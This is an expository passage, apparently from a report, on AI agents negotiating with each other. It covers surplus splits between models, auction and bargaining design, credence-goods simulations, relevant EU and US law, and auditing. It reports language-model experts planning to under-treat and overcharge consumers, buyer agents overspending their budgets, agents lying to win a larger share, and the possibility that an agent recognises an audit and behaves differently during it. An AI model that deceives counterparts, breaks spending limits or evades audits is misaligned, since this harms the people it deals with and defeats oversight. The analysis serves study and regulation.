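When a contract has several terms, an agent can't rely on a single walk-away price, but a program can calculate whether the whole contract is profitable. In the supply-chain game of Liang and Xu, the seller makes goods for 30 each and the buyer resells them for 60. Demand varies, averaging 80 units in the high-demand case. A contract for 80 units costs the seller 2,400 to fulfil and brings the buyer about 4,560 on average, because the buyer can't always sell all 80. A buyer who overlooked this would expect 4,800 and might agree to pay 4,700, but an automatic check would block that contract.

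Liang and Xu consider such checks essential for weaker models, which often accepted loss-making contracts despite instructions to reject them.

The protection depends on an accurate forecast. If the program expected the buyer to sell 70 units, it would estimate revenue at 4,200 and block a payment of 4,300, even though making that payment would have earned the buyer 260. A forecast that was too optimistic would let bad contracts through.

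Even a perfect check allows any payment between 2,400 and 4,560, so a stronger seller could charge 4,500 and leave the buyer with 60 of the 2,160 surplus. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro bargained with each other, neither accepted a loss-making contract, but the buyer's share of the surplus was 54% when GPT-5.2 was the seller and 43% when Gemini was.

### Equilibrium play and imitation

Equilibrium play is safe in two-player zero-sum games, but not in bargaining. In a single round of the ultimatum game, a receiver who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a sender who expects this will offer 0.1. These strategies form an equilibrium in which the receiver loses no deals but ends up with the same low offers that the deceiver worked to get accepted.

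Some rules limit an opponent's lead without requiring any beliefs about the opponent. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) studied one such rule, in which a player copies the opponent's last action if it earned more than the player's own, and otherwise repeats their own action. Their interest in the rule came from an experiment in which people competed against computer-run firms and, on average, easily beat every program except the imitator.

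In many symmetric games, where both players have the same options and payoffs, a weaker player can protect itself by imitating its opponent. It has been proved that no opponent can build up a total lead over the imitator larger than the biggest lead possible in one round, even if the opponent knows the imitation rule and plans ahead indefinitely. The guarantee fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent can win with paper, then beat the copied paper with scissors, and keep winning this way forever.

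In the earlier example of two competing firms, a leader that always produces 6 units earns twice as much as a rival that learns to best-respond, even if the rival has no swap regret. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, point out that the leader's advantage over such a learner can grow without limit. An imitator that starts at 4 units earns 8 in the first round, while the leader earns 12. The imitator then copies the leader, which raises total output to 12 and reduces the price to zero.

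At that point the imitator stops falling further behind the leader, but neither firm earns anything. As with permanent refusal, the rule protects the weaker side's income only if the stronger side cares enough about its own income to change course. The results cover only symmetric games, so they don't apply to a typical negotiation between a buyer and a seller.

### Randomising

An agent can reveal less about its private limits by randomising its moves, as *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* proposes. In the car example, the buyer's estimate depends heavily on the second concession. If the seller had conceded $600 instead of $750, the buyer would have estimated a limit of $12,500 by the same reasoning, compared with $11,250 for a concession of $900.

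Randomising means that some concessions will be larger than necessary and others too small to keep the buyer interested. The paper considers only an opponent who watches passively, so it leaves open how well randomising works against one who makes offers designed to test the agent's limit or who meets the same agent repeatedly. With enough meetings, an opponent could average out much of the randomness.

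Randomising can also reduce how much an agent loses by refusing offers. Suppose a receiver in the ultimatum game always accepts an even split but accepts 0.1 only half the time. Offering 0.1 then earns the sender 0.45 on average, compared with 0.5 for an even split. If the sender knows this and cares only about its own earnings, it will offer half, and no deals are lost. But a sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing from an even split. It would keep offering 0.1, half the deals would fail, and the receiver would average 0.05 a round.

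### Delegating to a stronger agent

A person or company can also hand the negotiation to a stronger agent. In Liang and Xu's experiments, this helped sellers more than buyers. A buyer using GPT-5-mini against a GPT-5.2 seller got 35.2% of the surplus, and switching to GPT-5.2 raised that only to 37.9%. A seller using GPT-5-mini against a GPT-5.2 buyer got 47.7%, and the same switch raised its share to 62.1%. Every negotiation between the two models ended in agreement, so the stronger model didn't lose deals by bargaining harder. Negotiations did take longer when GPT-5.2 was the seller, averaging 2.46 rounds, compared with 2.03 when GPT-5-mini was.

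Delegating to an agent doesn't guarantee a minimum outcome, so the user still needs a walk-away price or a profit check. The other side can also upgrade its model, and in Project Deal the two upgrades nearly cancelled out. A model that ranks highly overall may still be a poor choice for a particular role, as Qwen3-Max was when selling to other companies' flagship models. Liang and Xu recommend simulating the exact pairing of models before relying on it.

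The user can also change how patiently the agent bargains. Liang and Xu varied the cost of delay stated in the prompt while keeping the user's real cost fixed. When each round of delay cost the seller 30% of its profit, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt put the cost at 10%. When the real cost was 10%, accurate instructions worked best for all nine models as sellers, but five did better as buyers when the prompt overstated the cost.

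Exaggerating a seller's patience worked in an experiment where both agents received the stated figures as fact. A real buyer might doubt a seller who claimed to be in no hurry. A buyer that reasons more deeply would have more reason to doubt the claim, because it would consider why the seller was making it. Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when both users choose their agents' patience strategically.

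## Limits on the stronger agent and on the market

Others can help protect the weaker side. A market's operator can choose rules that limit what a stronger agent gains, a company can restrict its own agent, and the law can forbid some tactics. Most of these limits work only if someone can define, detect and prove a breach. Some auctions largely avoid this problem because an agent gains nothing in them by predicting what its rivals will do.

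### Auctions that don't reward reading others

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $8, the bidder gains $2 by bidding anything above $8. If the highest rival bid is $10.50, winning means losing 50 cents. The bidder's own bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding exactly $10 is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if honesty is always at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other participants do.

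An agent that could predict every rival's bid would still bid $10. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, notes that a bidder would gain nothing even by spying on the others. For the same reason, the level-k model predicts that players at every level above 0 will bid their true value. A bidder can still benefit from a rival's mistake. If a rival who values the item at $9 bids only $6, the winner may pay $3 less, even if it modelled no one.

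People often fail to see that honesty is their best strategy. In a second-price auction, a bidder who values an item at $10 may notice that bidding $11 could win it for $6, while bidding $10 could win nothing. To see that the extra dollar never helps, the bidder has to compare both bids against each possible set of rival bids. The choice is easier in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises until only one bidder remains. When the price is $7, the bidder can gain nothing by quitting and lose nothing by staying in until $10.

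Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at the first point where the honest strategy and any alternative differ, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of the alternative. The clock auction meets this condition, but the sealed-bid auction does not.

Li had students bid for money prizes in groups of four. In the last five of ten rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $4.99 in sealed-bid auctions and $1.77 in ascending clock auctions. Li also had groups divide four cash prizes, with students choosing in order of priority. The division differed from the one honest rankings would have produced in 36% of games when students submitted rankings in advance, and in 7% when they took turns picking. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models predict honest play in all these games, so shallow reasoning about others can't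 explain the mistakes.

Li's explanation for the clock's success is in dispute. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) reports that showing a clock to bidders who still submit a single bid removes about half of the difference between the two formats. Letting them bid as the price rises removes a further 12%, which could be due to chance. Seeing rivals drop out also helps. An operator may therefore be able to get much of the benefit by changing the display without changing the rules.

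Language models make similar mistakes. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had three models at a time bid for items worth between $0 and $49 to each of them. In sealed-bid auctions, Gemma 3 27B underbid by $5.30 on average and GPT-4o by $3.30. In clock auctions, they underbid by 30 and 50 cents, respectively. Asking four models to think about what the other bidders would do raised their average error from $3.16 to $3.93.

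Stronger models need less help, but they can still misread the rules. GPT-5 bid almost exactly what the item was worth. Claude Sonnet 5 normally did too, but its average error rose to $8.70 when Zhu and colleagues reworded the payment rule. In many of those cases, it correctly solved a different auction in which winners pay their own bids.

### When the operator can cheat

A strategy-proof auction protects bidders only if the operator follows the rules. Suppose the two highest sealed bids in a second-price auction are $100 and $60, and the auctioneer tells the winner that the second-highest bid was $99. The winner pays $39 too much and can't detect the lie from its own bid.

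Akbarpour and Li (2017), in *Credible Auctions*, study auctioneers who will break any rule if no single bidder can detect it. They look for auctions in which such an auctioneer would still choose to follow the rules. Among the revenue-maximising auctions they consider, the ascending auction is the only strategy-proof one that meets this condition. A sealed-bid auction in which winners pay their own bids also meets it, because the winner knows what it should pay. But in that auction, a bidder who can predict its rivals' bids can bid just above them, so modelling others is profitable again.

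An operator can also misstate its own rules. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Google wrongly told advertisers that bidding their true value was the best strategy in its ad auction. In that auction, each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. Suppose two advertising slots bring 10 and 9 clicks, a click is worth $10 to an advertiser, and its rivals bid $8 and $2. Bidding $10 wins the top slot at $8 a click and gains $20. Bidding $5 wins the lower slot at $2 a click and gains $72. An advertiser that trusted the advice would have earned less than one that studied its rivals. Anyone who knows the rules can check a claim like Google's, so this kind of misstatement is easier to prove than a hidden change to a bid.

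### Why bargaining can't work the same way

A negotiation between one buyer and one seller is harder to redesign. Copying the second-price auction would mean charging the buyer the seller's stated minimum and paying the seller the buyer's stated maximum. Neither side could then gain by lying. But if the seller's minimum is 40 and the buyer's maximum is 70, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 70, and somebody else has to cover the difference of 30.

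*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that if the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap and vary continuously, no voluntary mechanism can complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. This holds even if honesty only has to be each side's best strategy when the other side is honest. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible mechanism makes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, and it captures about 84% of the possible gains.

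A posted price is simpler and gives a deep reasoner no advantage. Suppose a platform sets the price at 50 and asks each side to accept or refuse. Each side does best by accepting whenever the price is profitable, whatever the other does. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this captures 75% of the possible gains from trade.

Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015) gives another reason to use posted prices. When traders report their values directly and the organiser can't observe their levels of reasoning, only posted prices make honesty optimal for every level above 0. If the organiser can observe the levels, the best rule exploits the traders' "predictably incorrect beliefs". Crawford's organiser does this to increase the traders' combined gains, but a platform that profits from the trades could use the same knowledge for its own gain.

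Someone neutral also has to choose the posted price, because a seller who fixes it at 90 is just making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. And a posted price works only if both sides already know what they are trading. For example, a company negotiating a supply contract may need to discover that its partner cares more about delivery dates than price, and a yes-or-no question about one price won't reveal that.

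### A market where buyers can't judge what they need

Economists use the term credence goods for goods and services that buyers depend on the seller to recommend, as a driver depends on a mechanic. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for credence goods with four GPT-5.1 experts and four GPT-5.1 consumers.

Each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, who can instead stay out of the market and earn 1.6. Experts post a price for each treatment, and consumers choose an expert. Without further rules, an expert can give the cheap treatment to someone with a big problem and charge for the expensive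 one.

In markets that lasted one round, experts with no stated objective intended to do exactly that. Consumers stayed away and the market collapsed. Erlei and Meub then tried two rules:

- **Verifiability.** Experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Those with no stated objective charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, so they earned 2 on the first and only 1 on the second. They always intended to give the cheap one. A consumer who worked this out would have expected to earn 1 and stayed out, but every consumer accepted.
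- **Liability.** Experts had to solve the consumer's problem. Every consumer entered the market and got adequate treatment, but these experts charged an average of 8 for either treatment, leaving consumers with 2, only 0.4 more than they would have earned by staying out.

Under verifiability, the consumers looked at how low the prices were and didn't consider what those prices would lead the experts to do. One more step of reasoning would have protected them. However, the experts may have profited from this mistake without modelling the consumers at all.

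Liability worked because the simulation made a breach impossible. Erlei and Meub point out that real customers often can't prove fraud or negligence, since they don't know what treatment they needed. The result therefore shows what a perfectly enforced rule would achieve, but not whether anyone could enforce it.

Reputation rules had mixed effects. When the same agents met for 16 rounds and consumers could recognise individual experts, experts with no stated objective under-treated 87% of big problems, down from almost all of them. Experts told to maximise their own payoff still under-treated every big problem. Consumers who faced these self-interested experts earned a total of 55 with reputations and 160 without. They would have earned 102 by staying out.

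Reputation may not have caused that drop. If half the problems are big and experts under-treat every big one, the combined income of an expert and a consumer can't average more than 3 a round. In the markets without reputations, it averaged 3.8, so consumers there probably had fewer big problems than intended. The fraud rates are more reliable evidence than the incomes, and they suggest that reputation barely restrained these experts.

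### Limits on an agent's aims

Changing the experts' objectives had a much larger effect. Erlei and Meub told some experts to aim only for fairness between themselves and the consumer, and others to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. The table shows results from the 16-round markets without reputations, with incomes averaged per round.

| Expert's objective | Big problems under-treated | Expert's income | Consumer's income | Expert's income with verifiability |
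|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 99.8% | 2.04 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Own payoff | 100% | 1.31 | 2.50 | 0.54 |
| Fairness | 1.7% | −0.01 | 5.55 | 0.85 |
| Combined payoff | 6.4% | −0.82 | 6.23 | 0.31 |

Without verifiability, an expert's owner would have given up all its income by choosing a fair objective, whereas fair experts earned slightly more than any others when verifiability was present. A company might therefore adopt a fair objective voluntarily in a market with verifiability but need to be forced to adopt one in a market without it.

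How an agent splits a surplus also depends on the exact form of its objective. Suppose a sale creates a surplus of 40, and an agent counts each dollar its counterpart gains as half a dollar of its own. It will try to take all 40, because conceding a dollar costs it 1 and brings back only 0.5. If it counts those dollars at full value, any split is equally good to it, which may be why the experts maximising combined payoff were willing to sell below cost. An agent with the kind of guilt measured in the trust game and an α above 0.5 would concede until each side has 20, which protects the counterpart but costs the agent's client up to 20.

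A regulator could define a breach of such a rule by the instructions a company gives its agent, but those instructions are private. One unfair deal doesn't prove that the instructions were selfish, because a fair agent can misjudge what its counterpart gains.

Agents can also fail to follow instructions. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the simulated purchases by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, notes that weaker buyer agents exceeded their budgets in more than 10% of cases. One agent with a budget of $500 paid $900 for a phone. Qwen2.5-7B never exceeded a high budget but exceeded 20% of low ones, so it broke the limit most often when keeping to it would have meant losing the deal. Newer models may do better, but a company that needs a firm limit can enforce it outside the model. Gilbert + Tobin describe payment tools that let users cap what an agent can spend, regardless of how it reasons.

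### Bans on deception and duties to disclose

A ban on lying is easier to enforce than a duty to be fair, at least when the lie concerns a recorded fact. If a seller's agent says an item cost 80 but the agent's instructions list the cost as 60, the transcript and the instructions prove the breach. Claims about rival offers can be checked the same way if companies have to keep records.

It is uncertain how much, if anything, a client loses by using an honest agent. In the negotiations described earlier, agents that lied tended to get a larger share of the surplus, but lying wasn't necessary to get one. Those comparisons were between models that differ in more than honesty. A better test would run the same model with and without a ban on lying.

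Even a perfect ban on false statements would allow much of the deception covered here. The sender in the ultimatum game and the buyer in the fruit market created false beliefs through their actions alone. The buyer's designers told it only to maximise its reward, so checking its instructions would not reveal any intention to deceive.

Disclosure is another option. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), the researcher Jiaxin Pei argues that companies should be more open about their use of AI, and that this may require regulation. It is easy to check whether a company disclosed that it uses an AI agent, but whether the information helps depends on the recipient. A user who learns that the other side has a much stronger model might switch to a better one or refuse to bargain, but the short-sighted player in the bait game would take the bait even after hearing about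 the trap.

Requiring every agent to disclose its model can also hurt the weaker side, because a strong agent would know at once which counterparts to exploit. Applying the rule only to businesses selling to consumers would avoid some of this risk.

### What the law covers in late 2026

After its market experiment, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". No major law deals specifically with one agent exploiting another's shallow reasoning, but companies that use agents still have to obey general rules on AI, consumer protection and trading.

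| Rule | Whom or what it protects | What an enforcer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | An AI system exploited the vulnerability, materially distorted behaviour, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | People in general | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distorted behaviour by impairing informed decisions, with significant harm done or likely |
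| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Consumers dealing with businesses | A misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair practice was likely to change the average consumer's decision |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Mainly consumers | A practice was deceptive, or it caused substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh |
| US ban on spoofing | Futures and related markets | The trader placed an order intending to cancel it |
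| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Financial markets | Among other forms of manipulation, orders gave or were likely to give false or misleading signals |

Article 5(1)(b) covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, which do not include ordinary limited reasoning. The chief executives who averaged one step in the guessing game were not vulnerable for any of these reasons. The article also refers to the vulnerabilities of natural persons, so it probably does not cover a seller's agent that exploits a buyer's software, even though a person bears the loss. Article 5(1)(a) has no list of vulnerabilities, but losing a few dollars on a $20 item would be hard to present as significant harm.

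The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a consumer's decisions. The directive also protects groups whose credulity makes them particularly vulnerable, if the trader could reasonably foresee that vulnerability. Credulity comes closest to the limited reasoning discussed here. A seller whose agent estimates each buyer's depth of reasoning might struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee the weakness. But the directive doesn't cover sales between private individuals, like those in Anthropic's market, or most dealings between businesses.

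The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with practices such as manipulative design and unfair personalisation. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act places no duties on anyone yet.

The US Federal Trade Commission considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something important to their decision. Its power over unfair practices may suit hidden exploitation better, because consumers can hardly avoid a loss they cannot notice, and the commission's policy recognizes that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The commission would still have to show that a higher price was an injury and not just a worse bargain. States have their own consumer laws, and a 2025 New York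 law requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price.

Market-manipulation rules implicitly protect shallow reasoners by forbidding certain orders, no matter how easily other traders could have seen through them. Exchanges also record every order and cancellation, so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

Proving intent is harder. At the American trial of Coscia, the spoofer mentioned earlier, the programmer who built the software testified that Coscia had wanted it to act like a decoy. If a program learned to spoof by trial and error, there would be no such conversation to testify about. The European rule is easier to apply to that program because a case can be based on the signals its orders gave. Both rules allow a trader to profit by predicting others correctly, as long as it doesn't mislead them.

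### Finding losses that nobody notices

Consumer law often depends on complaints, but in Anthropic's market people rated deals made by weaker agents just as fair as deals made by stronger ones. Their judgement may have been reasonable given what they could see. The buyer of the broken bike, for example, couldn't know that the same seller would have accepted much less with a different agent, because that deal never took place.

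An auditor can create that missing deal by replacing one model and keeping the item, the instructions and the other side the same. In Anthropic's experiment, Opus got $3.64 more on average than Haiku for the same item when Opus sold it in one mixed market and Haiku sold it in the other. When Anthropic used all 161 items that had sold at least twice and also allowed for the buyer's model, the seller's advantage fell to the $2.68 given earlier, so an audit that ignored the buyer's model would have overstated it.

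Using the same item also reduces the number of deals an auditor needs. Suppose prices typically vary by $10 around their average, and an auditor wants to measure a model's effect on price to within $1. With different items in each group, that takes about 770 deals per model. If the difference between two sales of the same item varies by only $5, about 100 pairs are enough. The auditor can simulate both sales, since no goods have to be exchanged.

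Swapping models can show whether a stronger agent gets better terms, but not whether it does so by modelling its counterpart's limited reasoning. To test that, an auditor could keep the seller's model fixed and pair it with two scripted buyers that have the same budget, alternatives and offers. One buyer would explain its offers in terms of the seller's likely strategy, and the other would seem to take everything at face value. If the seller repeatedly held out for more from the naive buyer, that would suggest its terms depended on how deeply the buyer appeared to reason. The auditor would still have to check that the naive buyer's wording hadn't signalled something else, such as greater eagerness to buy.

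The auditor running this test needs access to the agent a company actually uses, including its instructions and any software around it, and needs to repeat the test after updates. Otherwise, a company could pass with a fair agent and deploy a harsher one. An agent that recognised the test could also behave differently during it.

### The case for hard bargaining

Even a proven advantage isn't necessarily wrong. Defenders of hard bargaining can point out that both sides of a voluntary deal expect to do better than with no deal, and that a seller has no general duty to share the surplus equally. A client who hires a skilled negotiator expects loyalty, and an agent that gave weight to the other side's payoff without permission would be spending its client's money. A ban on using superior reasoning would also prohibit useful behaviour, since a negotiator has to understand the other side to find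 terms that suit both.

The US Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) supports part of this view. A merchant bought tobacco after learning, before the public did, that a peace treaty would end the British blockade. The price then rose sharply. The Court held that the buyer had no duty to share what he knew, but added that neither side may say or do anything that tends to mislead the other. American rules of conduct for lawyers similarly forbid false statements of material fact, but they don't ordinarily treat what a lawyer says about the price a client would accept as a statement of material fact.

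The reply is that these bargaining customs grew up among people who could often tell when they were facing a better negotiator, and who could learn from a bad deal or hire help. Someone whose agent loses a few dollars on every purchase may never find out. Zhu, Sun and colleagues warn that if large merchants use powerful models and consumers use small ones on their own devices, the combined losses could be significant. Comparing the outcome with no deal doesn't answer this objection, because a buyer who gets $1 of a $40 surplus still gains from the trade.

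The reply is most convincing when an agent creates a false belief or targets people who can't realistically protect themselves. It is weaker when two companies choose their own agents and one simply drives a harder bargain. In either case, a general ban on profiting from shallow reasoning would be very hard to enforce, because an agent that opens high with everyone can end up with the same price as one that has worked out how its counterpart thinks. Regulators could more easily punish false statements of fact, require businesses to keep records of negotiations with consumers, and let auditors test whether an agent charges naive buyers more.
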